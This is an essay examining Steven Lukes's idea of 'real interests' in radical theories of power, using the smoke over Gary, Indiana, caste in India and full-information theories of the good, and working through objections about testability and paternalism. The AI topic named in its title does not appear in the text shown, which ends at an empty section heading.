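# Real interests in radical theories of power: the concept, its critics and the challenge from AI

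## What radical theories of power mean by real interests

In social and political theory, the *real interests* of a person or group are whatever is good for them, as distinct from what they now say or think they want. Writers on power use the distinction when they suspect that people have come to accept, without being threatened, an arrangement that harms them. The British social theorist Steven Lukes gave the idea its standard form in *Power* (2005), a second edition whose core is his 1974 essay, reprinted almost unaltered.

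The essay addresses an old puzzle, which Lukes words as the sociologist Charles Tilly did: if domination so regularly hurts the people at the bottom, why do they comply? Tilly listed several possible answers. Subordinates may rebel, but covertly. They may get enough in return to keep them quiet, or become entangled while pursuing other things they value, such as esteem. Force and inertia may hold them in place, or they may lack the means to resist. Mystification, repression or the lack of another way of seeing things may keep them unaware of their true interests. Tilly's last entry was "all of the above", and Lukes agrees that the answers can be true together. But only the explanation that people are unaware of their true interests requires whoever gives it to know something about those interests that the people themselves do not.

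### Three views of power

Lukes was joining an American argument about who runs cities. In the 1950s C. Wright Mills had described the United States as run by a small elite, and Floyd Hunter had said the same of one large American city. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied that neither had examined actual decisions. In *Who Governs?* (1961) he examined decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and counted whose proposals won and whose lost. Different people won in different fields, so he found no single ruling elite. Lukes calls this approach the one-dimensional view, in which power is observed when one side prevails over another in an open conflict about policy. The label describes Dahl's method better than his wider thinking about power. David Baldwin points out in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that *Who Governs?*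 contains cases of subtler power, and Lukes quotes Dahl's remark in it that leaders "also shape preferences".

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that counting victories leaves out the fights that never take place. A group has power if it can keep a threatening issue off the agenda, so that officials debate only safe ones. They called this "nondecision-making", and Lukes calls the resulting picture the two-dimensional view. A researcher who adopts it has to look beyond the council chamber for grievances, including those that people have never managed to bring into politics. But if nobody has a grievance, open or hidden, Bachrach and Baratz presume that the consensus is genuine. They added that telling real from enforced agreement was perhaps a job for a philosopher.

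Lukes argues that A can exercise power over B by getting B to do what B does not want to do, but also by shaping what B wants, through control of information, the mass media or upbringing. People then form no grievance and accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, think the order of things natural, or even value it as divinely ordained. Lukes calls this the third dimension of power. Nobody has to plan it, since institutions can have the same effect through routine or inaction. There is still a "latent conflict" between the interests of those who exercise power and the real interests of those they exclude. The word "dimension" is slightly misleading because, as Daniel Little (2010) remarks in *Lukes on power*, the dimensions are more like tools in a kit than quantities measured along separate axes.

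### How interests enter the definition

Lukes finds one concept behind all three views of power. On page 30 of the second edition, he writes that A exercises power over B "when A affects B in a manner contrary ...". People affect one another all the time, mostly in trivial ways, so a useful concept of power has to distinguish the effects that matter. Lukes distinguishes them by whether they damage the affected person's interests.

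Suppose a company's publicity persuades a town to welcome a new mill. Lukes would class the campaign as influence if the mill is good for the town, since there is then no conflict of interests, and as an exercise of power if the mill is bad for the town. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about who did what and still disagree about whether the company exercised power, because they disagree about what is good for the town.

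Interests also help to supply an account of what B would otherwise have thought or done, which every claim about power needs. In an open conflict, the observer can point to what B asked for and didn't get, but if B is content, the observer has to argue for such an account. Lukes explains in a note that a latent conflict is one that would become a conflict of wants if the people subject to power became aware of their interests. The observer therefore has to identify those interests in order to say what the power prevented.

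Baldwin thinks it is a mistake to build interests into the definition of power. He follows Dahl, who argued that if the two terms are defined independently, one can still say everything one wanted to say about both, and can leave it to inquiry whether a given exercise of power hurt anyone. This seems right as a point about vocabulary, and Lukes himself conceded in 2005 that his formula fits only domination, which is one species of power. A researcher who follows Baldwin can report that a company shaped a town's wants, but the report is not especially radical unless it adds that the company did so at the town's expense, and that claim still requires an account of the town's interests.

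### Liberal, reformist and radical interests

Lukes treats "interests" as an evaluative word, because saying that a policy is in someone's interest gives a reason in its favour. People with different politics will therefore define interests differently. On pages 37 and 38, he sketches three such definitions, "extremely crudely" by his own admission.

The liberal takes people as they are and equates their interests with what they actually want, as shown by the policies they support when they take part in politics. The one-dimensional view presupposes this conception, which is why Dahl's colleagues could treat a conflict of interests and a conflict of policy preferences as the same thing. The reformist also goes by what people actually want, but thinks the political system gives some wants too little weight, and so looks for wants that are deflected, submerged or concealed. This matches the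 two-dimensional view, with its search for hidden grievances. The radical holds that the wants themselves may be products of a system that works against the people who have them. In such cases their interests are what they *would* want "were they able to make the choice", and the three-dimensional view depends on this conception.

The radical conception still ties interests to wants, but to the wants people would have in other circumstances. The German sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf instead treated certain interests as built into social positions, whatever the people in those positions thought. Lukes separates his view from this in a note, saying that Dahrendorf assumes what Lukes claims can be found out by evidence. To establish that a worker has a real interest in socialism, for example, somebody would have to show that the worker would choose it, not merely that he or she is a worker.

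### The smoke over Gary

Lukes relies on an example from *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, a 1971 book by the political scientist Matthew Crenson. Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation, while Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant employer, U.S. Steel, which had built the city. Crenson argued that for years the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up, without the company doing anything. One activist recalled that when activists did approach the company's executives, the executives would agree that pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head".

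Liberals, reformists and radicals would judge differently the case of a steelworker in 1950s Gary who breathes the mill's smoke and lives on its wages. A liberal looks at the policies he supports in public. If clean air is not among them, he has no interest at stake, and the company exercises no power over him by keeping quiet. A reformist asks whether he complains about the smoke at home and has given up on raising it publicly. If so, he has a grievance that the city's politics shut out, and the company's silence begins to look like power. If he doesn't complain even at home, and regards smoke as normal in a steel town, only a radical goes on to ask what he would want if he were able to choose. The radical could conclude that U.S. Steel has power over him through his lack of complaint.

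Lukes thinks the answer in Gary is easy because, other things being equal, people would rather not be poisoned, whether or not they say so. But he twice adds, in parentheses, the assumption that cleaner air would not have meant unemployment. Baldwin replies that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter", and it is hard to disagree. Gary Works employed 30,000 people at its peak, according to the Daily Journal, an Indiana newspaper. Time magazine reported that U.S. Steel later closed an open-hearth mill there, saying it could not yet curb the fumes. The mill had emitted 2,700 tons of grit a year, and closing it threatened 2,500 jobs in a city where unemployment was already near 15%.

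Some evidence suggests that residents saw the choice in these terms. According to a 2019 student review of *Environmental Inequalities*, the historian Andrew Hurley found that everyone in Gary in the 1940s put secure employment ahead of clean air and water, though a student review is weak support for so broad a finding. The same review describes workers and residents organising over pollution in later decades, including a coalition across race and class that pressed for cleaner coke ovens and eventually broke apart. This history fits the radical account, in which people discover an interest they had all along, but it fits equally well if people always disliked the smoke and began to object when they thought they could do so without losing too much.

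The steelworker may know his interests perfectly well. He wants clean air and a wage, and has judged, perhaps correctly, that he cannot have both. This is Tilly's answer that subordinates get something in return. The company might still have great power over him, but it would act through his options rather than his beliefs. To find the third dimension here, one would have to show, for instance, that the company had taught him to believe in a trade-off that did not exist, or had kept him from learning what the air was doing to his lungs. Crenson's evidence does not show this, because his two case studies concern the politics of the cities and his wider comparison of 51 cities used interviews with political leaders. Lukes himself places the study on the borderline between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional views.

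### Polsby's objection and Lukes's promise

In 1963, more than a decade before the essay appeared, Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, criticised the sociological theory that social classes have objective interests, which an analyst can identify whatever the members of the class say. If workers oppose a policy that the analyst says is against their interests, their opposition confirms the theory. If they support it, the analyst can charge them with "false class consciousness", meaning that they mistake their own situation. No behaviour could count against the theory, so Polsby concluded that its claims were metaphysical and not empirical. He preferred to treat agreement between classes as harmony of interests and disagreement within a class as conflict. If Gary's steelworkers had said they would rather have the smoke and the jobs, he would have recorded that as their interest.

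His colleague Raymond Wolfinger made the point more sharply in 1971. If people do not behave as a theory predicts they would if left to themselves, either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

Lukes answers that the identification of real interests "ultimately always rests on empirically supportable and refutable hypotheses" (pp. 28–29). The observer has to justify the claim that people would have thought or acted differently, and name the mechanism that stopped them. He concedes that this is difficult and that the evidence will be indirect and never conclusive. But the difficulty of showing that power was exercised does not mean that it was not.

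The case of Gary suggests how the promise might be kept. East Chicago serves as a comparison for what Gary might have done without a single dominant company, and it acted on air pollution thirteen years sooner. If cities without such a company had left their air just as dirty for just as long, that would have counted against Crenson's explanation, so Polsby's charge that nothing could count against such claims is too strong here. However, Lukes notes that most of Crenson's correlations across the 51 cities lay between 0.20 and 0.40, and that the data support the hypotheses only weakly.

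A comparison of cities is also not enough to identify people's real interests. It provides evidence about what communities do when no single company dominates them, but it does not establish how much clean air should weigh against a wage, or that a longer life is worth having, which Crenson attributed to the observer's opinion about the value of human life. Lukes accepts that value judgements enter here, and calls power an "essentially contested" concept, one whose proper use people will dispute without end. But he says that B, rather than the observer or the powerful, should identify B's real interests, choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy", that is, free enough of A's power. The steelworker would therefore decide what his own interests are, but under conditions he does not live in. How well hypotheses about his interests can be tested depends on the evidence about what he would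 choose under those conditions.

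## The test of what people would choose if they were freer

Lukes makes real interests depend on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances. His only example of relative autonomy, in brackets on page 37, is democratic participation. He adds in a note that the point needs a sustained discussion of autonomy and refers readers to his other work for it, so anyone who wants to use the test has to assemble it from remarks scattered through the essay.

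### The steps of the test

To apply the test to the steelworker in 1950s Gary, an observer first names the suspected power, which is U.S. Steel's hold over what people in the city thought worth raising. The observer then imagines the man's life without that hold but otherwise as unchanged as possible, works out from whatever evidence there is what he would choose, and compares that with what he accepts now. If he would still accept the smoke, the suspicion fails. If he would choose cleaner air, then cleaner air was in his real interest, but before blaming the company for his contentment, the observer must also show how the company produced it.

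Lukes uses the same supposition in two ways that are easy to confuse. On page 44 he uses it to establish the causal claim that A changed what B thinks or does, and on page 37 to establish what is good for B. An employer who talks his workers out of drinking has changed what they want, since they would drink without him, but it doesn't follow that drinking is good for them. To infer B's interests from the causal claim, one has to assume that what B would want without A's influence is a good guide to what is good for B.

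R. A. Young attacked this assumption in 1978. He saw no compelling reason why people should act in their own interests when nobody constrains them, and thought Lukes was committed to the odd view that people act against their interests only because of power. G. W. Smith (1981), in *Must Radicals be Marxists?*, replied that Young had misunderstood. "Men may act autonomously against their interests", he wrote, but all their interests must be reducible to their autonomous preferences. This avoids the odd view, since a free man may smoke even though he would prefer not to.

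The test does not help when a free person prefers the wrong thing because there is something they don't know. Lukes asks whether cigarette companies exercised power over the public before anybody supposed that smoking might be harmful, and answers "Surely not", because the companies could not have known. A smoker of that period may have been as free as anyone ever is and would still have gone on smoking, so the test would imply that cigarettes were in his interest.

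### Connolly's version

Connolly (1972), in *On 'Interests' in Politics*, offered a definition that handles the case of the smoker better. Policy x is more in a person's interest than policy y if that person, after experiencing the results of both, "would choose x as the result he would rather have for himself". A smoker who had experienced both lung disease and a life without cigarettes would presumably choose the life without cigarettes.

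Lukes quotes the definition with approval, but in his own test the observer imagines B with more freedom, rather than with more experience as in Connolly's. Connolly's definition also only compares policies, so x can be more in someone's interest than y even when both are dreadful. And the words "for himself" exclude what people would choose for the sake of others. A steelworker who would put up with the smoke so that his wages could send his children to college may be acting admirably but, in Connolly's sense, against his interests. Lukes's wording does not distinguish a free choice of this kind from a self-interested one.

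However, a radical will want more than experience of both options. Suppose a domestic servant's employers have taught her since childhood that she is unfit to run her own life. After a year of independence and a year of service, she may well find independence frightening and go back. Service is then in her interest by Connolly's definition, even though the radical distrusts what her employers taught her. This is presumably why Lukes, in the note that quotes Connolly, adds that he too connects real interests with autonomy as well as choice.

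People also cannot compare outcomes when one of them is death. If the steelworker dies of lung disease at fifty-five, he cannot later say that he would have preferred cleaner air. Even when people can compare two outcomes, the order in which they experience them may matter, because ten years away from the smoke will change how it smells to someone who returns. Smith likens this test to the one Mill applies, "or purports to apply", in *Utilitarianism*, where people who have known two kinds of pleasure decide which is higher.

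### What people did when power relaxed

Nobody can observe what B would have chosen, but a suspected power sometimes weakens, and an observer can then see what people do. Lukes takes this idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote in a Fascist prison that a subordinate group may live by two conceptions of the world at once. In "normal times" it professes one borrowed from its superiors, while another appears in its actions, "occasionally and in flashes". Lukes keeps the practical advice to watch how people behave in abnormal times, without insisting that groups have a conception of the world all their own. He gives the example of the Czechs in 1968, when the communist authorities relaxed their control.

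Gramsci's example was the Catholic Church, which suffered "incalculable" losses during the French Revolution. It is a poor example for this purpose because, as Gramsci says, the Church's contact with the faithful was "violently interrupted, for political reasons". A villager who stopped going to mass because the revolutionary authorities had driven out the priest had come under a different power without becoming free to choose.

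Most of Lukes's evidence concerns caste in India, which outsiders have often taken for a real consensus on values different from their own. He first cites the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas, who found that low castes could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rites of the Brahmins, the highest caste. Srinivas called this Sanskritization. Lukes anticipates the objection that people who climb a hierarchy accept it. He answers that climbing was forbidden in theory, since caste was supposed to be hereditary and fixed, so there was a gap between what people professed and what they did. That seems fair, but the gap shows only that the climbers wanted a higher place in the hierarchy, not that they wanted a society without one.

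Lukes next cites A. H. Somjee's 1972 study of an Indian village that had begun to elect its council, the panchayat. Somjee reported that respect for age, the cohesion of caste and kin groups, and the standing of families all "gradually declined" over five successive elections. Lukes uses this to show what universal suffrage did to the lower castes' acceptance of hierarchy. The passage he quotes does not quite show that, because villagers can defer less to their elders and stick together less as a caste while still believing that some castes are above others.

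The change was also slow. If the villagers had been egalitarians all along and lacked only a safe way to say so, one would expect a sharp drop at the first or second election. A gradual decline over five elections looks more like people acquiring new attitudes from a new institution. A defender of Lukes could plausibly say that autonomy takes practice, but that would mean the elections were helping to form the preferences they were supposed to reveal.

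Lukes sees the conversions of the Untouchables, whom caste rules placed below everyone else, as even stronger evidence for his view. At various times they had turned to Islam and to Christianity, which proclaimed equality. In 1956 large numbers became Buddhists, led by B. R. Ambedkar, a jurist born an Untouchable. Twenty years earlier he had told an audience that a religion was not worthy of the name if it did not recognise them as human beings, give them water or let them into its temples.

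This is good evidence against the idea of a consensus, since many people at the bottom plainly did not accept their place and left when they saw a way out. But Lukes concludes from it that "the internalization of subordinate status is a consequence of power", and the conversions may even count against that claim. Ambedkar's speech is a list of grievances. People who already feel a grievance and leave at the first opportunity have not internalised very much, and in Lukes's own scheme a grievance without an outlet belongs to the two-dimensional view. To find the third dimension, an observer would have to know before the power weakened that people sincerely accepted their status, and then see them reject it afterwards.

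The converts also did not choose alone, since a leader of great authority had spent two decades arguing for a way out of Hinduism. Most of those who followed him came from his own caste, the Mahars, and it is hard to say whether the Untouchables who remained Hindus were less free, were less persuaded or simply disagreed. Lukes records in a note that caste lines persisted among the Christian and Muslim converts, so they were not free of the old power either.

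Lukes allows for mixed cases, in which some groups accept some parts of a value system and reject others. He is right to be cautious about evidence from people's behaviour in freer moments, because it can refute a supposed consensus much more easily than it can establish what is good for them. In a later encyclopedia article, Lukes (2012) still asked how anyone would ascertain that a consensus was the result of "the power to mislead". He observed that mainstream economics avoids the question by taking preferences as given.

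### How much power to remove, and whose

"Relative" autonomy comes in degrees, and Lukes does not say how much is enough. In Gary, the observer could suppose only that U.S. Steel's executives had taken a public stand on the smoke, or that nobody feared the company, or that the city had several large employers, as East Chicago did. Supposing the company away altogether would not work, because it built Gary, and without it there would be no Gary steelworkers whose choices the observer could consider.

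These suppositions may well produce different answers. With other mills to work at, the man might support a smoke ordinance that he would oppose if U.S. Steel were the only employer. But the difficulty is largely practical. The observer can specify the change and then check whether the man's choice stays the same under larger and smaller ones. If he would choose cleaner air in every version that leaves him a city to live in, the vagueness of "relative" doesn't matter. If his choice varies between versions, the observer has learned something about his options but cannot yet identify a single thing that he really wants.

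The test is harder to apply when other people also influence B. Suppose A's influence has gone, but some third party C, perhaps a priest, a husband or a political party, goes on shaping what B wants. Lukes foresaw one version of this problem. He distinguishes an "effective" exercise of power, where A's action makes the difference, from an "operative" one, where A and somebody else both act on B and either would have been enough. In the operative case, removing A alone changes nothing, so A seems not to be responsible. Lukes therefore words his counterfactual to remove any other sufficient condition as well. He sets aside the problem of how to identify such cases, calling it "a whole issue in itself".

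Bradshaw objected to this test in a 1976 critique in the journal *Sociology*. B may escape A's power only to come under C's, and there are others behind C. If an observer keeps removing them until nobody is acting on B, B is left choosing in a barren, asocial setting, where it is doubtful that anyone would have recognisable wants. The steelworker wants a wage, clean curtains and the good opinion of his neighbours because he lives among other people.

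Lukes replied in the same volume and, according to Smith, admitted that his notion of radical power is "in a sense Marxist" because it involves real interests. This concedes where the notion comes from, but it doesn't address the objection that B would be choosing in isolation. The 1974 essay suggests a better answer. If democratic participation is an example of relative autonomy, B does not have to choose in isolation, because people taking part in democratic politics have others around them who argue and try to win them over. On page 57, Lukes also applies the phrase to people who exercise power. They act within limits set by social structure, but have "a certain relative autonomy and could have acted differently". There the phrase clearly means some room for choice, not freedom from all influence.

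But if B is to keep some influences and lose others, the observer has to decide which to remove, and the definitions make that decision circular. C's influence counts as power only if it is contrary to B's interests, and B's interests are what B would choose when free of power. So the observer cannot tell whether to remove C's influence without knowing B's interests, and cannot find out B's interests without first deciding whether to remove C's influence. This problem does not arise for A, who is already suspected of exercising power, because the observer can remove A's influence without first deciding whether it was power. But removing everyone's influence in the same way would recreate Bradshaw's empty setting.

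If A persuades B to change course by giving good reasons, Lukes is inclined to say both that A has exercised power, because A caused the change, and that A has not, because B accepted the reasons autonomously. He sees "no way of resolving this antinomy". He can leave the question open in an essay on the concept of power, but an observer setting up the test has to decide which influences to allow, since the union organiser, the doctor and the company's publicist all offer the steelworker reasons. The observer needs a separate rule about acceptable influence, for instance that it must not involve lying or withholding what the other person needs to know. The test therefore breaks here as a matter of principle, because no amount of evidence about B can supply that rule. Adding one would repair the test, but B's choice would then no longer be its only standard.

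### Why these conditions count

B would choose one thing when hungry, another when rich, and perhaps a third after a week of prayer. In a 1981 article, also in *Sociology*, Ted Benton asked why the choices B would make under relative autonomy should be the ones that determine B's interests. Anyone who singles out one set of conditions is judging what matters, so the test again depends on the observer's values, even though it was meant to leave the verdict to B.

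Connolly had accepted this nine years earlier. He wrote that every criterion of interests draws attention to wants "formed under specified conditions" and away from wants formed under others. This applies to liberals too, since they go by the wants people have under present conditions. Benton's question is therefore no more a problem for radicals than for liberals, but radicals still need to answer it.

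A natural defence of the test is that people judge their own interests best when nobody is dominating them. Many will accept this, but a devout villager might believe that people see clearly through obedience, and that a young man free of his elders chooses worst of all. Better evidence of what young men choose when they are free of their elders would not change his mind, because he denies that such choices reveal what is good for them. Lukes can hardly object that this disagreement is one of principle, since he said from the start that interests are an evaluative notion.

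### Knowledge instead of freedom

Some moral philosophers have looked for conditions that are harder to reject. Even the devout villager presumably does not want to be mistaken about the facts. On a *full-information theory*, what is good for a person depends on what that person would want if fully informed and reasoning well. This is close to Connolly's idea, but it requires the person to know far more than the results of two policies.

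Richard Brandt set out one version of this test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, without praise or blame from others. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. He expected some desires to fade, including those based on false beliefs, artificially instilled by a culture, or exaggerated by early deprivation. That list would suit a radical theorist, but whether a desire fades is a question of psychology, and a thorough enough upbringing might leave a wish to obey that no fact could dislodge.

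Peter Railton complicates the test in his 1986 article *Moral Realism*. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines a Lonnie who knows all this, and asks what this informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, rather than what he would want for himself.

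Lukes's test could use the same adjustment. A freed B chooses what suits their own situation, which may be bad advice for the actual B. The servant would answer her employer back if she were free, but if she does so tomorrow, she will lose her place and her lodging. Her freer self might therefore advise her, as she is now, to keep quiet and save money. In Gary, too, a steelworker with several mills to choose from might vote for a strict ordinance at once, but still advise his counterpart in a one-company city to find out first what the company would do. The 1974 wording is defective because it ignores this difference in situation, but radicals can fix it without giving anything up.

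Other objections to full information are harder to answer. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel pointed out that, to compare the lives open to someone, the ideal judge has to know what each is like from the inside, not just from reports. But if the judge lives through them one after another, the earlier lives affect how the later ones are experienced. Some lives also depend on not knowing the alternatives: nobody can find out what unquestioning obedience is like while remembering a dozen other ways to live. Sobel considered wiping the judge's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but doubted that a judge in that condition could be trusted. Connolly's B has only two sets of results to compare, but faces the same difficulty when they amount to two ways of life.

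Connie Rosati raised another doubt in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What people notice and are moved by depends on their character. A being that could take in everything about every possible life would need a character very unlike yours or mine, so it is unclear why I should treat its preferences as a guide to what is good for me.

These objections matter most for choices between whole lives. The steelworker needs to know what the smoke is doing to his lungs, what it would cost to clean it up and whether the mill would close. If the figures were available, he could learn all this in an afternoon and remain much the same person, so the obstacles to his making an informed choice are practical. The servant deciding between dependence and independence would have to become someone for whom independence was a real possibility, and Sobel and Rosati give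 reasons to doubt that more facts would change her in this way.

### Whether the chooser is still B

Freedom can change the person choosing, just as knowledge can. In a note to the 2005 edition, Lukes credits Mill with an answer to the problem of justifying claims about what people would otherwise choose. Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* that if there had been a society in which men did not control women, we might know something for certain about the differences between their natures. But that society would provide evidence about women in general. A woman of fifty who has spent her life under a husband's authority did not grow up there, so its women's preferences are at most a clue to what she might have wanted.

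An observer can apply the test to her in two ways. The first is to imagine her free from today onward. The choice is then certainly hers, but she still makes it with the upbringing that the radical distrusts. The second is to imagine her raised differently from birth. That removes the upbringing, but also the marriage, friendships, faith and skills that make up most of what she cares about. This woman may be the same human being in a philosopher's sense, but it is hard to see why her preferences should settle what is good for someone with a different life.

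Better data would not remove this difficulty, which grows as the power goes deeper. If a company has only kept a fact from the steelworker, the observer has to imagine very little. If a system of authority has formed someone since infancy, the observer has to imagine that person's whole life without it, and the more of the life that changes, the less the person choosing resembles B. The test therefore works worst in the cases where Lukes most needed it, those in which power has shaped people deeply enough to make them sincerely content.

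Smith describes a Marxist way round this problem. In Marx's picture, as capitalism runs into its contradictions, workers become conscious of themselves as a class and develop new ways of living together, so their autonomy grows alongside the experience they need to judge. The people who finally choose are the same people who were once subordinate, so nobody has to imagine a substitute for them. But this solution requires believing that history goes this way. Smith dismisses as "sheer sophistry" the common argument that the workers' eventual judgement can be trusted because people without property have no interest of their own to bias them. They may, he says, have a sectional interest in destroying property.

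One can keep the idea of gradual change and drop the prophecy. Somjee's villagers did not have to become different people to vote in five elections, and afterwards somebody could have asked them whether they would go back. The answer would have been their own, but the elections would have helped to shape it, and it would have come too late to guide anyone deciding whether to hold the first one.

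## The charge of paternalism

For Lukes, B's real interests are what B would judge them to be if B were freer, but somebody else has to work out what that judgement would be. Critics have therefore accused Lukes of paternalism, which means setting aside people's own judgement for their own good. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue about power and social structure, Hayward and Lukes (2012) recall that opponents denounced the very idea of real interests as anti-empirical, "arrogantly paternalist" or covertly Marxist.

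The charge usually treats three complaints as one: that observers cannot know what is good for B, that they insult B by claiming to know, and that the claim gives them an excuse to coerce him. But one complaint can be justified when another is not. A doctor who tells a patient that he will die without a blood transfusion probably knows what she is talking about, and few patients would feel insulted. If he refuses on religious grounds, she still must not hold him down and treat him. A stranger who tells the same man that he has wasted his life insults him, but may know nothing about him and have no wish to make him do anything.

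### Speaking for B

In the 1981 article where he asked why relative autonomy should be the privileged condition, Ted Benton distinguished *self-ascription* of interests, where people say what their own interests are, from *other-ascription*, where somebody else says it for them. Lukes's test relies on B's choice, but the observer decides which conditions count as free enough and what B would choose under them. However well the observer means, Benton wrote, "this is still other-ascription of interests, and not self-ascription".

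Benton is right about this, and Lukes, who quotes the passage in 2005, does not deny it. When the steelworker in Gary says that the smoke doesn't bother him, he is ascribing an interest to himself. He also does so if he moves away and says ten years later that it ought to have bothered him. But when a sociologist says in 1950 that the man would mind the smoke if he were freer, that is the sociologist's opinion, even though the steelworker is the subject of the sentence.

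Still, people ascribe interests to one another all the time, and often correctly. McCoy (2014), in *"False Consciousness" and Democracy*, a conference paper that defends part of the idea of false consciousness, notes that we can know children need calcium without asking what they like to eat. Knowing what is in somebody's *best* interest is much harder. In an example McCoy takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a professor could spend a few months doing research in Europe, but family life would suffer somewhat. The trip serves one of the professor's interests and damages another, so nobody can say whether it is in the professor's best interest without weighing the two. McCoy adds that when we say people are "acting against their interests", we normally mean that they have weighed their interests wrongly.

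A doctor in Gary could have known that the smoke was bad for the steelworker's lungs. To say that he was acting against his interests, she would also have had to know how much his lungs mattered compared with his wage, his children's schooling and his standing among his workmates, which he was much better placed to judge. The complaint about knowledge is therefore strong against verdicts on a person's interests as a whole, but weak against claims about particular harms.

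It also matters whether B can correct the observer. The Hungarian Marxist György Lukács held that a theorist could infer the thoughts "appropriate" to the workers' situation from an analysis of society, and that what workers actually thought was merely material for the analysis. Nothing they said could count against the analysis, which is the fault Polsby found in theories of class interest. McCoy repeats a critic's description of this approach as "epistemologically authoritarian". An observer who tells the steelworker that he is wrong about the smoke need not take this approach. If the steelworker answers that he has read the figures and would still rather keep the mill open, the observer can treat his answer as evidence and perhaps withdraw the claim.

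### Academics and dupes

In 1997 the political scientist Colin Hay criticised Lukes's "deeply condescending conception of the social subject as an ideological dupe". On this conception, as Hay describes it, bourgeois indoctrination has pacified ordinary people, and the academic discerns their genuine interests for them from a "perch in the ivory tower". He called this both "logically unsustainable" and "politically offensive". Better evidence could answer the first objection, which concerns knowledge, but it would not remove the offence, because people can resent a remark even when it is true.

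Lukes replies that recognising a power to mislead people is not "loftily condescending". He is surely right about the simpler kinds of misleading. If U.S. Steel had hidden what the smoke contained, saying that the steelworker didn't know would not insult him. Someone who controls the information can deceive anybody, including academics. Saying that B is mistaken becomes insulting when the observer blames the mistake on some incapacity in B, or claims to be immune to influences that supposedly overwhelm everybody else.

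Hay's picture also leaves out the many cases in which the critic belongs to the group. When Ambedkar urged other Untouchables to leave Hinduism, he was ascribing interests to other people, but he did so as one of them and wasn't looking down on them. Such a critic can still be wrong. A union organiser who works in the mill may misjudge his workmates' interests as badly as any professor, though they will find it easier to tell him he is wrong.

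Lukes supports his reply with a passage from the philosopher Susan Bordo about women who diet or have cosmetic surgery. Some are mystified, she writes, but many know exactly what they are doing. The routes to success in a sexist culture are well advertised, and women are not "dopes" to follow them when their happiness and economic security may depend on it. These women look sensible because they understand their position and make the best of it. This is Tilly's answer that subordinates get something in return, which doesn't require them to be wrong about anything. Lukes can therefore avoid condescension in this way only where he doesn't need the idea of real interests that people fail to see. He still has to say that the mystified women are mistaken.

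Saying so need not be disrespectful. Gilabert's *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique* separates four questions about a critic's claim: whether it is true, whether the critic is justified in believing it, whether the critic addresses people considerately, and whether the claim is likely to move them. A claim's truth does not depend on how considerately the critic makes it. On this view, Hay's complaint is mostly about how critics address people, and a critic can meet it by arguing with people rather than about them. I would add, in Hay's favour, that writers on ideology have more often argued about people than with them.

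### Ruling people in the name of their real selves

Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning about coercion in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He allowed that coercing people is sometimes justifiable for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. Someone who does this at least admits to overriding what people want. But rulers may go on to claim that people already want the goal in their "real" selves, whatever they say. Rulers can then "bully, oppress, torture" them and maintain that nobody has been coerced, because the victims are getting what they truly want. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what people would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

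Lukes's definition avoids this equation because it relates B's interests to what B *would* want, and leaves it clear that B wants something else now. But when Lukes says that identifying these interests is up to B, he comes closer to the impersonation than he needs to, because he presents an observer's conclusion as though B had reached it. Benton's correction also helps here, because observers who admit that the judgement is theirs cannot also pretend that B has consented to it.

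Lukes saw the danger in 1974, when he asked whether A can exercise power over B in B's real interests (pp. 36–37 of the second edition). Suppose the city council in Gary passes a smoke ordinance against the steelworker's wishes, and cleaner air really is good for him. Lukes considers two ways of describing this. In the first, the council has "short-term power" over the man because they openly want different things, but the power relation is "self-annihilating" because it ends if and when he recognises his real interests. In the second, controlling people who object violates their autonomy, and since they have a real interest in autonomy, such control cannot be in their real interests.

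Lukes was attracted by the appeal to autonomy, which holds that controlling people who object cannot be in their real interests. But he was inclined to say instead that power exercised in someone's real interests ends once that person recognizes those interests. He thought the appeal to autonomy would provide "an anarchist defence" against tyranny but would also turn all or most influence into power. A radical wants to distinguish a council that cleans the air from a company that pollutes it, and could not do so if the only test were whether a steelworker objected.

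This is a good reason not to rely on autonomy alone, but Lukes dismisses the appeal to it too quickly. The appeal applies only when B objects or resists, not when B accepts the influence. Autonomy is also only one of the steelworker's interests, so its loss does not show that the ordinance is against his interests overall, just as the strain on the professor's family does not show that the professor should stay at home. Lukes could have counted the loss of autonomy as a real harm and weighed it against the harm to the man's lungs, without making it decisive every time.

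The answer Lukes preferred also fits poorly with his own definition of power. Under that definition, A exercises power over B only by affecting B contrary to B's interests. If the ordinance serves the steelworker's real interests, it should not count as power even in the short term. Lukes can call it power only by returning to the liberal view, which measures the man's interests by what he says he wants. The appeal to autonomy fits the definition better, because damaging B's autonomy harms one of B's interests.

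Lukes admitted that his preferred answer was open to misuse "by seeming to provide a paternalist licence for tyranny". Any ruler can promise that the subjects will be grateful one day, and the words "if and when" set no deadline. Worse, a ruler who controls the schools and newspapers may well produce that gratitude through the third dimension of power. As a safeguard, Lukes insists on evidence and counts B's recognition only if B reaches it independently of A's power. This prevents a regime from citing approval that it has taught its subjects to give. However, until the power is relaxed, B's verdict can only be forecast, and the regime, which will be the first to offer a forecast, has the most to gain from a wrong one. Even a correct forecast would show only that the power relation will end, not that it was right to begin it.

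### A standpoint outside B's wants

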